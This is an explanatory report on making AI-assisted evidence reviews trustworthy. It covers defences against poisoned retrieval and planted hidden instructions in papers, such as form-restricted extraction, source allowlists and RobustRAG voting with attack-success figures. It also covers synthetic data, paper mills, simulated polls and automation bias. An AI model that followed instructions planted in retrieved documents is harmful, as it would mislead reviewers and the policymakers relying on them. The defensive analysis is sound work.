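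A safer approach is to limit what the model can do when it reads a paper. It should receive only that paper and a form with fields for the population, outcome, result and supporting quote. It shouldn't be able to search, open links, send messages or change the eligibility criteria. Software rejects any output that doesn't fit the form. If a paper contains hidden instructions to recommend a drug, the form has no field for a recommendation. The instructions might still change a number, but only in that paper's record, where the quote check may catch it.

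*Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of defences, lists a test by Leong that gives some support to restricting the system. Attacks succeeded 77.8% of the time against defences that worked on the input. A "memory sandbox" reduced the success rate to 0% for eight of nine models, but for the ninth the rate rose to 100% when attacks came through retrieved documents. A team should therefore test such restrictions on the model it plans to use.

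Checking for hidden text also requires comparing the file's text with the visible page. Lin describes a method in which software extracts the text from the file, renders the page as an image, reads the image with text recognition and compares the two versions. Any text found only in the file needs checking, though it may be harmless, such as an image description for blind readers. Lin gives no error rates for this method, and it can't detect false claims in visible text.

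### Deciding which sources to admit

A source admission rule, set before the search, defines where documents may come from. A health review might accept papers from named databases, records from trial registries and guidelines from listed bodies, and require a person to approve anything else.

*Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) tested a strict control that admitted only documents on a fixed list. The measured retrieval of planted text fell from 0.969 to 0. The planted documents weren't on the list, so the software excluded them without checking whether they were false.

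A list of approved documents works for building regulations because known authorities issue them. Medical evidence comes from thousands of research groups, and a list from last month would exclude this month's trials. A health review therefore has to approve whole databases or journals, which may still contain adversarial papers, as arXiv did.

The same system also checked each answer against its evidence and declined to answer if it couldn't confirm a sentence. Attack success fell to zero, but the system declined 76% of all queries, including 73% of the clean ones. A ministry that saw only the attack success rate would not know that the system had become of little use.

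### Answering from each passage separately

If a model reads all the passages together, one planted passage can influence how it uses the others. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced RobustRAG, which prevents this by having the model answer from each passage separately and then combining the answers.

With multiple-choice questions, the answers can simply vote. The planted passages can't change the winner if

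lead among the real passages > number of planted passages.

Suppose a system takes a majority vote of ten passages, one of them planted, on whether beta-blockers help patients whose hearts pump normally. If the nine real passages give seven votes for "no" and two for "yes", "no" leads by 5. The planted passage can at most narrow the vote to 7–3, so the answer stays the same. If the real passages split 5–4, the planted one can produce a tie, and the real majority's answer is no longer guaranteed.

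Suppose three of five passages are planted. The two real passages can supply at most two votes, so the planted ones win 3–2. No vote-counting rule can fix this unless the system has some other reason to give the planted passages less weight.

Passages without relevant information don't count in the vote, so planted passages have more influence in data voids, where few sources address the question. If only one of nine real passages addresses it, a single planted passage is enough to tie the vote.

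Free-text answers need an extra step because they can express the same finding in different words, such as "no benefit" and "the drugs did not help." RobustRAG extracts keywords from each answer, counts how many answers contain each one, and has the model write a final answer from the frequent keywords. With ten relevant passages and the settings for short questions, a keyword must appear in at least two answers, so one planted passage can't introduce a new keyword by itself.

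This limits the influence of each passage, but an owner with 50 sites would still get 50 votes. The system should therefore group passages by owner, and by the trial they describe, before counting them.

### What the defences achieve

The medical tests above measured attacks without a defence. The best before-and-after figures are for general-knowledge questions and short biographies. These are Xiang and colleagues' results for the keyword version of RobustRAG, with one planted passage in ten:

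| Model and task | Attack | Attack success, before and after | Ordinary performance, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral 7B, short questions | Instructions | 66%, 15% | 69%, 71% correct |
| Llama 2 7B, short questions | Instructions | 97%, 12% | 61%, 64% correct |
| Llama 2 7B, short questions | False evidence | 76%, 11% | 61%, 64% correct |
| Mistral 7B, biographies | Instructions | 100%, 0% | Score of 78.4, 64.8 |

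Mistral answered 71% of the short questions correctly in ordinary use, but Xiang and colleagues could prove for only 38% of all the short questions that a planted passage would never change the correct answer. RobustRAG also took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long as the ordinary method.

Shen and colleagues found a larger loss of ordinary accuracy. With GPT-4o-mini, RobustRAG reduced accuracy on short questions from 77% to 71% and the score for biographies from 81 to 61.2. Their method, which scored 76% on short questions and 80.1 on biographies, finds the largest group of documents whose answers don't contradict each other and breaks ties in favour of documents that rank higher in the search. When the top-ranked document contained adversarial instructions, accuracy on short questions was 49% without a defence, 68% with RobustRAG and 70% with their method.

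Newer methods build on the same idea. *PRA-RAG* (2026) samples several groups of three passages and combines them. Its default test includes one planted passage among eight. *Protection Is Not One Event* lists an attack success rate as low as 1%, with 71% accuracy, for provably robust aggregation.

How testers count successful attacks can change which defence looks best. Dahal and Xiong tested TrustRAG, which filters passages and resolves conflicts between them. With one planted passage, the attacker's claim appeared in 60 of 100 answers both with and without TrustRAG. But many of the answers produced with TrustRAG mentioned the claim only to question or reject it. When a judge model counted only answers that endorsed the claim, there were 35 without TrustRAG and 11 with it.

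A defence can also create new errors, so Dahal and Xiong calculate

net reduction = attacks prevented − attacks introduced.

By the cruder count, TrustRAG prevented 20 cases and introduced 20, but a hand check confirmed 16 of the preventions and only 6 of the introductions. Tests should also report how many harmless documents a defence removes, as *GuardRAG* (2026) does.

The number of planted passages can also affect detection. One detector in Dahal and Xiong's test, which looked for unusual retrieval scores, stopped 59 of 60 otherwise successful attacks with one planted passage, but none with five. The system retrieved only five passages per question, so the planted ones could fill the whole prompt and leave few normal passages for comparison.

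### When the lone source is right

Voting suppresses a lone correct passage just as it suppresses a lone planted one. Suppose a system retrieves nine reports of observational studies that found a benefit from beta-blockers, plus the analysis of five randomised trials, which found none. The vote is 9–1 for a benefit, so the system rejects the finding of its best source. The debate method tested on RAMDocs has the same weakness.

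Giving better sources more weight solves this problem but creates another, because a planted document that looks like strong evidence will also get more weight. Suppose five real trials each have a standard error of 0.10, and a planted paper reports one of 0.03. If the pooling formula assumes the true effect is the same in every study, the planted paper gets 69% of the total weight. A random-effects analysis with τ² = 0.01 reduces this to 27%, which is still more than any real trial gets.

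For evidence synthesis, it therefore makes sense to keep the separate reading and drop the vote. The system extracts a separate record from each document, and statistics software pools the results, then repeats the analysis leaving out one source at a time. If removing a source changes the conclusion, a person verifies that source before the report relies on it. They confirm that the journal published the paper, that its numbers match the trial's registry entry and that the investigators exist. The five-trial analysis would pass this check and keep its full weight despite being outnumbered.

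## Synthetic data and AI-generated studies

Synthetic data can make a report misleading even when nobody inserted it to deceive. This happens when the report presents model-generated numbers or text as observations of the world.

People call four different things synthetic, and each can be evidence of something different.

| Kind | Example | What it can be evidence of | What it can't show |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
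| Declared synthetic dataset | A hospital releases artificial records modelled on its patients | Patterns in the real records that the generator preserved | Anything the real records don't contain |
| Simulated survey respondents | A model answers a poll as 1,000 invented voters | What the model predicts people would say | What people think |
| Fabricated or mass-produced study | A trial of patients who never existed, or the sixth paper on one association in one public dataset | If fabricated, nothing about the treatment. If mass-produced, whatever the shared dataset supports | Independent confirmation |
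| AI-written pages that repeat one another | Twenty websites restate one press release | That the claim is in circulation | That anyone checked it |

### Datasets modelled on real records

Hospitals often can't share patient records, so some release artificial ones. One way to generate them is with a Gaussian copula, which *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) calls a standard model for synthetic tables. It learns how often each value occurs in each column and how strongly each pair of columns is correlated, then draws new rows with the same properties.

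Data generated with a copula can be very close to the original. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, compared generated respondents with real ones on two US surveys. For each real respondent, they measured the distance to the generated respondent with the most similar full set of answers. They then divided the 95th percentile of these distances by the same figure for distances between real respondents. A score of 1 means that the generated respondents are as close to the real ones as another real sample would be. The copula scored 1.04 and 1.09. The test favours the copula because they fitted it to the same respondents they compared it with.

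A generator that preserves only the relationships between pairs of columns can lose patterns that involve three. For example, the finding that beta-blockers help patients with an ejection fraction of 40–49% but not those above it involves the drug, the ejection fraction and the outcome. If the generator loses this pattern, even a careful analyst of the synthetic records would find no difference between the groups. Privacy adds to the problem because a synthetic record that nearly copies a real one can expose the patient, which gives a hospital a reason to make synthetic records less like the real ones.

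Synthetic records are useful for writing and testing analysis code before a team gets access to the real ones. The team should then rerun the code on the real records. Any result from the synthetic records alone should be reported as provisional.

### Simulated survey respondents

In silicon sampling, a language model receives a profile, such as that of a woman in her thirties with a degree, and answers a questionnaire as that person. Repeating this with many profiles produces a simulated survey sample.

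For Pew Research Center's *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026), researchers built a "digital twin" of each of several thousand members of Pew's survey panel and had Claude Opus 4.6 answer three recent surveys in the members' place. Across nearly 300 questions, the simulated results were off by 12 percentage points on average, and by more than 15 points on about 28% of questions. For example, simulated approval of President Trump was 46%, while the actual figure was 34%. The twins' answers also varied too little. Nearly half the questions had an answer option that no twin chose. Pew Research Center's *How well synthetic polls capture the diversity of public opinion* (2026) reports that 98% of the twins chose the answer that China gains more than the United States from trade between them, 56 points above the real share.

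Pew ran the model on its low reasoning setting, and newer models may do better. But on a subset of questions, GPT-5.1 made the public look too extreme and Opus 4.6 made it look too moderate, so the same correction wouldn't work for both.

The polling firm Verasight got better results on familiar questions. *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* (Morris, Leff and Enns, 2026) describes a simulation that combined census records, earlier survey data and GPT-5.4. It came within 2.1 points of the real figures on Trump's approval and 1.8 points on voting intentions for Congress, but the average error over all 16 questions was 6.6 points. Increasing the number of simulated people from 500 to 5,000 only reduced the error from 6.8 to 6.7 points, because a larger sample doesn't correct the model's own mistakes. Verasight sells surveys of real people and Pew conducts them, so neither is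 disinterested, although Verasight did publish its successes.

Simulation has produced its best results on other tasks. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) cites a study in which GPT-4's predictions of treatment effects in 70 experiments had an adjusted correlation of 0.91 with the real effects. This is impressive, but the correlation would be the same if every predicted effect were doubled, so it doesn't show that the predicted sizes were accurate. In another study, simulated people matched real people's survey answers 85% as well as the real people matched their own when asked again. That simulation used a two-hour interview with each person, so it still required talking to people. These results support using simulation to try out a questionnaire or decide which experiments to run, but not to report public opinion.

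### A perfect record and a new policy

Suppose a simulated public has matched every past poll exactly. A ministry asks it about free buses paid for by a higher fuel tax, a policy nobody has polled, and 50% of the simulated people are in favour. Should the ministry believe that figure?

A perfect record of matching published polls doesn't show that a simulation reproduces how people form opinions, because a system that had memorised every poll would have the same record. That system would have nothing to look up for a new question, so the record alone is not enough reason to believe the simulation's answer to one.

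Even if the system memorised nothing, past polls may not be enough to determine the answer. Suppose they found 50% support for free buses and 50% for a higher fuel tax, and people will back a package of the two only if they like both parts. Support for the package is 50% if the same people like both, 25% if the two opinions are unrelated, and zero if nobody likes both. A simulated public with any of these three patterns would match the past polls exactly.

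Language models seem to get these combinations wrong. On Kumagae and Kaneko's measure, six models scored between 1.20 and 1.37, depending on the survey. Drawing each answer independently at random from the real totals scored 1.16 and 1.25. That comparison is unfair to the models because they received only a few facts about each person, while the random draws used the real totals. When Kumagae and Kaneko adjusted the models' totals to match the real ones, the models did better than the random draws but worse than the copula. Stronger models and more reasoning helped in some cases but never beat the copula.

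The few tests on unfamiliar questions also give reason for doubt. In an early Verasight test with a small model, the simulation put the wrong side ahead on a new question about housing rules. The later simulation was off by 12.8 points on awareness of events in Venezuela that happened after the model's training.

A more convincing record would come from questions on subjects close to the new policy that pollsters asked people only after the model's training ended. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) likewise asks what human evidence on the specific target would justify trusting a simulation. Even with such a record, the simulation would only forecast a poll's results, so the ministry should survey the public if its decision depends on public support.

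### Fabricated and mass-produced studies

Paper mills are businesses that sell manuscripts to researchers. They produce fabricated studies, which report data that nobody collected, and mass-produced studies, which may analyse real data but follow a template that needs only a new pair of variables for each paper. *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research* reports more than 400,000 suspected paper-mill papers over 20 years.

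AI makes fake papers easier to write. In *Will AI speed up literature reviews or derail them entirely?*, a 2025 comment in *Nature*, Reynolds and fellow conservation scientists at Cambridge warned that such papers could undermine evidence synthesis. A University of Cambridge summary calls the problem "poisoned literature" and gives the example of the AI Scientist, a system whose paper passed peer review for a workshop at a machine learning conference. This is a weak example of fakery, since the system ran the experiments it reported. It shows that a machine-written paper can pass review, but not that the literature is filling up with invented data, so the warning is best understood as a forecast.

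Fabricated trials are hard to count because a well-made one looks like a real trial. By one estimate, 26% of the trials submitted to the journal *Anaesthesia* were problematic, but that figure may include honest errors and may not apply to other journals.

Mass-produced papers are easier to count. Many use NHANES, a US government survey that combines interviews, physical examinations and laboratory tests. Anyone can download its data. *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries* (Suchak, Aliu and colleagues, 2025) counts papers that link one factor in NHANES to one health condition. It found an average of four a year from 2014 to 2021, then 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023 and 190 in roughly the first nine months of 2024.

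When researchers test many factors, some will look significant by chance. Suchak and colleagues took 28 papers that each linked a different study's factor to depression and applied the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction. It sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest and, in simplified form, accepts the *k*-th one if

p ≤ 0.05 × *k* / (*m* × *c*), where *c* = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*m*.

For 28 results, *c* is about 3.93. The link between muscle mass and depression failed because its p-value of 0.008, which looks convincing alone, is above the limit of 0.0068 that applies even at 15th place in the list. Only 13 of the 28 associations passed.

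The figure of 13 depends heavily on the choice of correction. All 28 associations would pass the more common Benjamini–Hochberg version, which leaves out *c*, because even the largest p-value was 0.044. But 28 probably undercounts the tests, since it includes only published associations and a recent NHANES survey had over 700 variables for researchers to try. The 13 is therefore a useful illustration of the problem, not a count of true findings.

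The same growth appears in other datasets. *Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity* (Spick, Onoja and colleagues, 2026) examined 36 health and biomedical data sources in OpenAlex, an index of scholarly work. For nine of them, publications had risen well above the 2014–2022 trend. Together the nine had 23,005 papers in 2025, 11,577 more than forecast. Their output tripled between 2022 and 2025, while papers mentioning genomics, used as a comparison, grew by a factor of 1.4. Titles also became more alike. For one database of US death records and other health statistics, the share of titles containing "trends" rose from 20% to 69%.

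The figure of 11,577 is how many more papers appeared than were forecast, so it can include sound research and isn't a count of fake or AI-written papers. The evidence linking the excess to AI is mainly its timing and the papers' formulaic titles.

### One result counted four times

These papers follow the same template, and many also repeat the same analysis. In *Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era*, Maupin, Suchak and colleagues (2025) found 411 NHANES papers that shared an exposure, an outcome and a national population with at least one other paper. In one year, six papers reported on the link between chronic kidney disease and the same diet and lifestyle score.

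Counting copies of a study as separate studies can make a weak result look strong. Suppose a study finds an effect of 0.10 with a standard error of 0.08. The 95% confidence interval is 0.10 ± 1.96 × 0.08, or −0.06 to 0.26, so the result is compatible with no effect. If four papers report this result from the same data and a system pools them as four studies, the standard error falls to 0.08 / √4 = 0.04. The interval becomes 0.02 to 0.18, so the effect looks established even though the extra papers add no new data.

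The usual warning signs don't appear. The four results agree perfectly, so I² is zero and the evidence looks consistent. Removing one paper at a time doesn't reveal the problem either, because the remaining three give an interval of 0.01 to 0.19.

Often the papers overlap only partly, for example because one uses survey years 2014–2018 and another 2016–2020. If *n* results have the same standard error *s*, and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, the standard error of their average is

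*s* × √((1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) / *n*).

With four results and ρ = 0.5, this gives 0.063, and the interval runs from −0.02 to 0.22. In this example, a correlation of just over 0.2 is enough for the interval to include zero, so even modest overlap matters.

Synthetic datasets carry the same risk. If a generator produces four artificial records for each real patient, standard software will halve the standard error.

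A system that counts papers or citations can also favor copies over a better study. Maupin and colleagues describe an analysis of NHANES data in which the link between low vitamin D and depression disappeared after adjustment for diet quality and access to food. They found three simpler papers that reported the link, which had 30 citations, compared with 2 for the more careful analysis.

AI-written web pages can also spread a claim this way, if each page draws on the last. Joyner (2026) warns in *From model collapse to citation collapse* that AI search may also concentrate attention on already widely cited work. A system could then find the same source by several routes and count it as several sources that agree.

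### Tracing where the data came from

The first control is to label every source with its provenance when it enters the review. The label records whether people collected the data, a generator modelled them on real records, or a language model simulated them. If the provenance is unclear, the label is "unknown". The label also includes the trial registration number, the dataset and survey years, or the name of the model that produced the data.

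A label can be wrong because the researchers were deceived. An online survey may contain answers from bots whose owners want the payment. Pew Research Center calculated that someone with five bot accounts could make $30,000 a month from surveys that anyone can join, but only about $22 a month from Pew's panel. Pew selects panel members at random and limits how often they take part. The label for a survey should therefore include how it recruited participants.

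The next step is to group sources by origin before pooling or counting them, and software that compares wording isn't enough for this. Maupin and colleagues had language models rewrite three published NHANES papers and changed the numbers to suit a slightly different set of patients, which took about two hours per paper. A leading plagiarism checker scored the new versions at 14% to 26% overall similarity, with no single source above 5%, the level at which an editor might take notice. The test covered only three papers, but the method is easy enough that others could repeat it.

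Matching papers by dataset, years, exposure and outcome works better. The team then keeps one estimate per group, normally the most complete analysis. For a public dataset such as NHANES, the team can also rerun the analysis with all the available years. Suchak and colleagues found that only 4 of 14 papers on one inflammation marker had used all the available years.

The report should also present synthetic evidence separately. It should never pool simulated polls with real ones, and it should name the model used for each simulation. For the bus policy, the report could state that a simulation predicted 50% support and that no one has yet surveyed people about it.

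### Checking whether a trial can be trusted

Many fabricated trials would pass a risk-of-bias assessment, because a forger can describe perfect methods. Wilkinson, Heal and colleagues (2025), in *INSPECT-SR*, offer a separate tool for judging whether a randomised trial's data and findings are trustworthy. It has 21 checks in four groups:

1. **Notices after publication (3 checks).** The reviewer looks for retractions and expressions of concern, including those on the research team's other papers.
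2. **Conduct and transparency (5 checks).** These cover ethical approval, registration, and whether the team could plausibly have recruited so many patients with its resources.
3. **Text and figures (2 checks).** The reviewer looks for copied text and manipulated images.
4. **Results (11 checks).** These look for impossible or contradictory numbers.

Some checks in the last group use simple arithmetic. If 20 patients each rate their pain with a whole number, the average must be a multiple of 0.05, so a reported average of 3.47 is impossible.

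The reviewer rates each group of checks as "no concerns", "some concerns" or "serious concerns", and the overall rating should normally be at least as severe as the worst of the four group ratings. No fixed number of failed checks decides the rating. Trials with serious concerns stay out of the review, and the team runs the analysis with and without trials that have some concerns. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend that two people rate each trial independently, before anyone extracts data.

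In user tests, an assessment took a median of 45 minutes, so two people assessing 20 trials would need about 30 hours between them. Of the 40 testers, 37 thought their judgements were reasonable, but this doesn't show how many fabricated trials the tool catches. Wilkinson and colleagues reasonably argue against using retractions to measure its accuracy, because journals leave many bad trials unretracted, but without that comparison the tool's sensitivity is unknown.

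One failed check, such as missing registration, shouldn't decide whether a trial is judged genuine. In the VITALITY study, Xu and colleagues found that 81.3% of retracted trials were unregistered, but many honest trials are also unregistered, especially older ones. *Fortified Human Milk Compared with Unfortified Human Milk*, a review that used INSPECT-SR, found ten trials with no reported protocol or registration number and rated this as "some concerns", which seems right. The review also raised substantial concerns about one trial, partly because the researchers hadn't concealed which group the next patient would join. That is a risk-of-bias problem, which INSPECT-SR isn't meant to assess, and a team that treats it as evidence of an untrustworthy trial could exclude a weak but genuine one.

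INSPECT-SR does not test for fraud, since an honest mistake can also produce impossible numbers. It covers only randomised trials, so it doesn't apply to the NHANES papers, but Wilkinson and colleagues plan versions for other study designs.

AI may make the arithmetic checks less useful. A forger who invents a table of averages can easily make them inconsistent, but averages calculated from software-generated patient records will add up. Reviewers then need the participant-level data, which they can check for duplicated patients, visits on days when the clinic was closed, and combinations of values that real patients rarely have. A separate tool for such data already exists, and an extension of INSPECT-SR is in development. But the copula's scores suggest that a generator fitted to real records could pass many statistical tests. If a review's conclusion depends on a trial, someone should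 also confirm with the hospital or ethics committee that the trial took place.

The last control is to repeat the synthesis without the suspect studies. The team should remove all the papers from the same origin together, because removing them one at a time can leave the result unchanged, as with the four copies above. If the conclusion depends on the suspect group, the report should give both results and explain the concern.

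### What AI-text detectors can establish

An AI-text detector can't show whether a study's data are real, because it assesses only the prose. Excluding every paper it flags could remove a sound trial because the researchers used a language model to improve the English in their report, and could still leave in a study of invented patients that a forger wrote up by hand.

Detecting AI-written text is a poor way to find fabricated data when honest authors also commonly use AI. As a hypothetical example, suppose that 20 of 1,000 papers contain fabricated data, and that AI helped write 16 of these and half of the other 980. A detector that identified AI-written text without error would flag 16 fabricated papers and 490 genuine ones. Only about 3% of the flagged papers would be fabricated, compared with 2% of all the papers, and the detector would miss four fabricated ones. Real detectors also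 misclassify some text.

Some papers contain text that suggests nobody read them before publication. Mo and colleagues mention Geppetto, a Springer Nature tool that looks for AI-generated nonsense. Another sign is the "tortured phrase", an odd substitute for a standard scientific term, but Maupin and colleagues' rewritten papers contained none. A flag is therefore a reason to check a paper's data and references sooner, especially since invented references are more common in papers whose wording suggests AI help. It doesn't justify excluding the paper, and unflagged papers still need the other checks.

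## What human checking catches

Most of the controls described so far rely on a person to judge the hard cases, such as a reference without a match or a trial with impossible numbers. How many errors that person catches depends on how the check is set up.

As a control, human oversight means that a named person compares a specific part of the output with a specific source, and has enough time to do it and the power to reject what fails. For example, a statistician might compare every death rate with the trial's results table, have 30 minutes per trial and be able to block publication. The statement "An expert reviewed the report" is too vague to show whether any of this happened, and a formal duty to oversee an AI system can be just as vague.

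People use the word "review" for four different checks:

| Form | What the person does | What gets past it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent double work | Extracts the data without seeing the other version, then compares the two | Errors that both versions share |
| Verification | Compares the AI's entries with the source | Omissions and plausible errors |
| Spot check | Verifies a sample of the entries | Most errors outside the sample |
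| Sign-off | Approves the finished report | Anything a reader can't see in the report itself |

Cochrane requires independent double extraction for outcome data, according to *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Semi-Automated Versus Human-Only Data Extraction* (2026), a protocol for a study that compares the two methods. Teams with less time often have one person extract the data and another verify it.

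A sign-off mainly establishes who is responsible. Peer reviewers also approve papers, and most of the fabricated references in bioRxiv preprints remained in the journal versions. *Bibliometric, methodological and reporting characteristics of systematic reviews* (Bastounis, Lagojda and colleagues, 2026) examined 188 reviews that declared the use of AI or other automation tools. The reviews' statements about how the AI's output was validated were so uniform that readers can learn little from them about what anyone checked, though 92% of the reviews used the tools only for writing. A record of who decided what, which *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026) recommends for AI-assisted research, would be more informative.

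### Why a reviewer may miss an error

The argument for human review usually goes like this:

1. The reviewer looks at the item that contains the error.
2. The reviewer can see the source.
3. The reviewer can recognise the error.
4. The AI's answer doesn't sway the reviewer.
5. Therefore, the reviewer catches the error.

A reviewer can miss an error if any one of the four premises fails. If each premise held independently for 90% of errors, the reviewer would catch about 66% of them (0.9⁴).

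Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested a task much like data extraction. They showed 2,784 online workers ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. For each table, the workers judged whether a figure supposedly extracted by an AI was correct. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves and made some of them wrong.

The participants do seem to have examined the tables, spending an average of 48 seconds on each after the first three. A bonus for the most accurate 10% made no clear difference, though it was only £0.75. Some participants had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected the AI's, and they rejected fewer figures than the others did, including fewer wrong ones. A form that makes rejecting an entry more work than accepting it can therefore leave more errors uncorrected.

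Reviewers are least likely to look for information the model left out, such as a side effect. This is a serious gap because the models in *What Level of Automation is "Good Enough"?* (2025) rarely extracted wrong data but often omitted key information. People also skip checks more often when they have a lot to attend to, according to research cited in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026).

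Beck and colleagues' participants always had the source on the screen, which isn't true of everyone who uses AI for research. In *How Researchers Navigate Accountability, Transparency, and Trust When Using AI Tools* (Gautam, Choi and colleagues, 2026), 15 researchers, mostly doctoral students, thought aloud while they used AI tools to explore and summarise literature. They found it hard to establish where the output came from, and its confident tone made it difficult to tell which parts most needed checking. Their workarounds often added work. Because they knew they were being recorded, they may have checked more than they normally would.

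Whether reviewers recognise an error depends heavily on its type. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures copied from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors that contradicted a definition printed at the bottom of the screen. In another table, the AI's figure was correct, but recognising this took some knowledge of emissions accounting. Only 21% of participants got it right, so human review can introduce errors as well as remove them.

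Each of these rates comes from at most a few tables, and specialists would probably do better. Still, the same difference is likely in evidence synthesis. A checker needs no training to see that 8.1% has become 1.8%, but does need it to notice that a death rate covers only the patients who completed treatment.

### How much does the AI's answer sway people?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers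 and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

Training in the use of AI doesn't seem to remove automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial from 2025, 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour course diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-4o. Physicians whose advice contained planted errors in three cases scored 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for those with unaltered advice. The trial had no group without AI, so some of this gap may come from losing good advice rather than following bad advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a study of 223 health professionals that did have a baseline, and wrong advice reduced accuracy below it.

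*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found mixed evidence, with automation bias in nine studies but not in four others. Many of the nine gave online workers tasks in which they had no stake, such as judging whether an offender would reoffend. Studies of experts doing tasks from their own work found much weaker evidence of automation bias, or none. The radiologists are a counterexample, but no patient depended on their ratings. A reviewer whose name will appear on a report to a ministry may take more care.

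In Beck and colleagues' experiment, participants who were sceptical of AI missed fewer errors but also rejected more correct figures. All participants saw figures labelled as coming from an AI, so the experiment can't show how many errors they would have missed without the label.

### When the AI and the person miss the same errors

Suppose a draft contains 1,000 errors. An AI checker misses 5% of them and a person misses 10%. If their misses are independent, 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5% of the errors, or 5, get past both checkers. But a confusing table can mislead both. If the person catches only half of the 50 errors the AI missed, 0.05 × 0.50 = 2.5%, or 25 errors, get past both.

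Testing the AI and the person separately wouldn't reveal the difference, because in the second case the person can still miss 10% of the 1,000 errors. Those 100 would include 25 of the 50 errors the AI missed and 75 of the 950 it caught.

Comparing two checkers' lists of errors can mislead a team about how many errors remain. A common estimate of the total multiplies the number of errors each checker found and divides by the number both found, which works only if their misses are independent. Here one checker found 950 errors, the other found 900, and 875 were on both lists, which gives an estimate of 950 × 900 / 875, or about 977. Together they found 975, so the team would conclude that about two errors remained, when the true number is 25.

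The person and the AI are more likely to miss the same errors if the person sees the AI's answer first. Beck and colleagues warn that agreement between reviewers can overstate quality when they all saw the same suggestion. Having two people verify the same AI-filled form therefore doesn't replace two independent extractions. But if the person is especially good at catching the errors that the AI tends to miss, fewer than 0.5% of errors may get past both.

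### AI-assisted extraction in real reviews

*Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues, 2025) is the best comparison of AI-assisted and human-only extraction. In six ongoing systematic reviews, one group extracted data with Claude and verified the output, while another group worked without AI. Adjudicators who didn't know which method had produced which version compared 9,341 data items from 63 studies. The last three rows of the table come from Gartlehner's slides, *Opportunities and Challenges for Data Extraction with a Large Language Model* (2025).

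| Measure | AI-assisted | Human-only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 91.0% | 89.0% |
| Sensitivity (share of available data extracted correctly) | 89.4% | 86.5% |
| Major errors | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| Missed data | 5.5% | 6.5% |
| Fabricated data | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| Median time per study | 84 minutes | 125 minutes |

The two methods were about equally accurate. The published confidence intervals for accuracy don't overlap, but they are probably too narrow, because errors within one study tend to occur together. The AI-assisted method's time savings were more striking, but they didn't occur in every review. In a review of nerve blocks for pain after surgery, the AI-assisted method took 85 minutes per study and the human-only method took 60. The study used Claude 2.1, 3 Opus and 3.5 Sonnet, so newer models may do better.

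These results describe the finished extraction, so they don't show how many of Claude's errors the reviewers caught. They may also leave out shared errors, such as a result that both groups overlooked, because the adjudicators went back to the papers only when the two versions differed. The protocol for the newer comparison, which uses Claude Sonnet 4.6, has the same limitation.

*Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System in Evidence Reviews* (Ishikane, Kataoka and colleagues, 2026) reports a small randomised trial in which five reviewers completed 20 extraction tasks on papers about mpox. AI assistance saved an average of 7.9 minutes per paper, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 minutes lost to 17.3 saved. Accuracy was 100% in both groups, but this is weak evidence that the AI did no harm, because with nine correct results out of nine, the true error rate could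 be as high as 28%. The model also received only the first 10,000 characters of each paper, probably less than half of a typical one, so a perfect score suggests that the test was too easy to reveal omissions.

### The right comparison

Human-only reviews contain errors too, so it would be unfair to reject AI-assisted extraction because some errors get past the reviewer. Gartlehner cites earlier studies with error rates of 34–36% for a single reviewer, 16–24% when a second person verified the work and 14–16% for independent double extraction. The definitions differ from those in the table above, but these rates suggest that most of the benefit comes from having a second person at all.

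Many reviews also don't report the double extraction that Cochrane requires. Bastounis and colleagues sampled 188 reviews that declared using AI or automation tools. Of these, 34% reported extraction by two independent reviewers, 13% said they hadn't done this and 53% didn't say. Other reviews may differ. The team's own data extraction shows why a second reader matters. One researcher extracted the data, four others verified it, and they had to discuss at least one entry for 45 of the 188 reviews.

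A ministry should compare an AI-assisted process with the one it would otherwise use. Two processes with the same error rate may not be equally safe, because random errors partly cancel out when results are averaged and systematic errors don't. Beck and colleagues cite research in which people made more systematic errors when correcting machine suggestions and more random errors when working alone. If ten equally weighted trials each have an independent random error of typical size *e*, the error in their average is about *e*/√10, or 0.32*e*, but it is still *e* if a model misreads all ten by *e* in the same direction.

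### Designs that help

Having reviewers decide before they see the AI's answer is the most direct way to keep it from swaying them. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research showing that this reduces over-reliance. In the systematic review *Acceptance and Commitment Therapy for Children, Adolescents, and Young Adults With Cancer*, two people extracted the data independently and only then compared their work with output from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Working in this order loses most of the time the AI would save, so it makes sense to reserve it for results that the main conclusions depend on.

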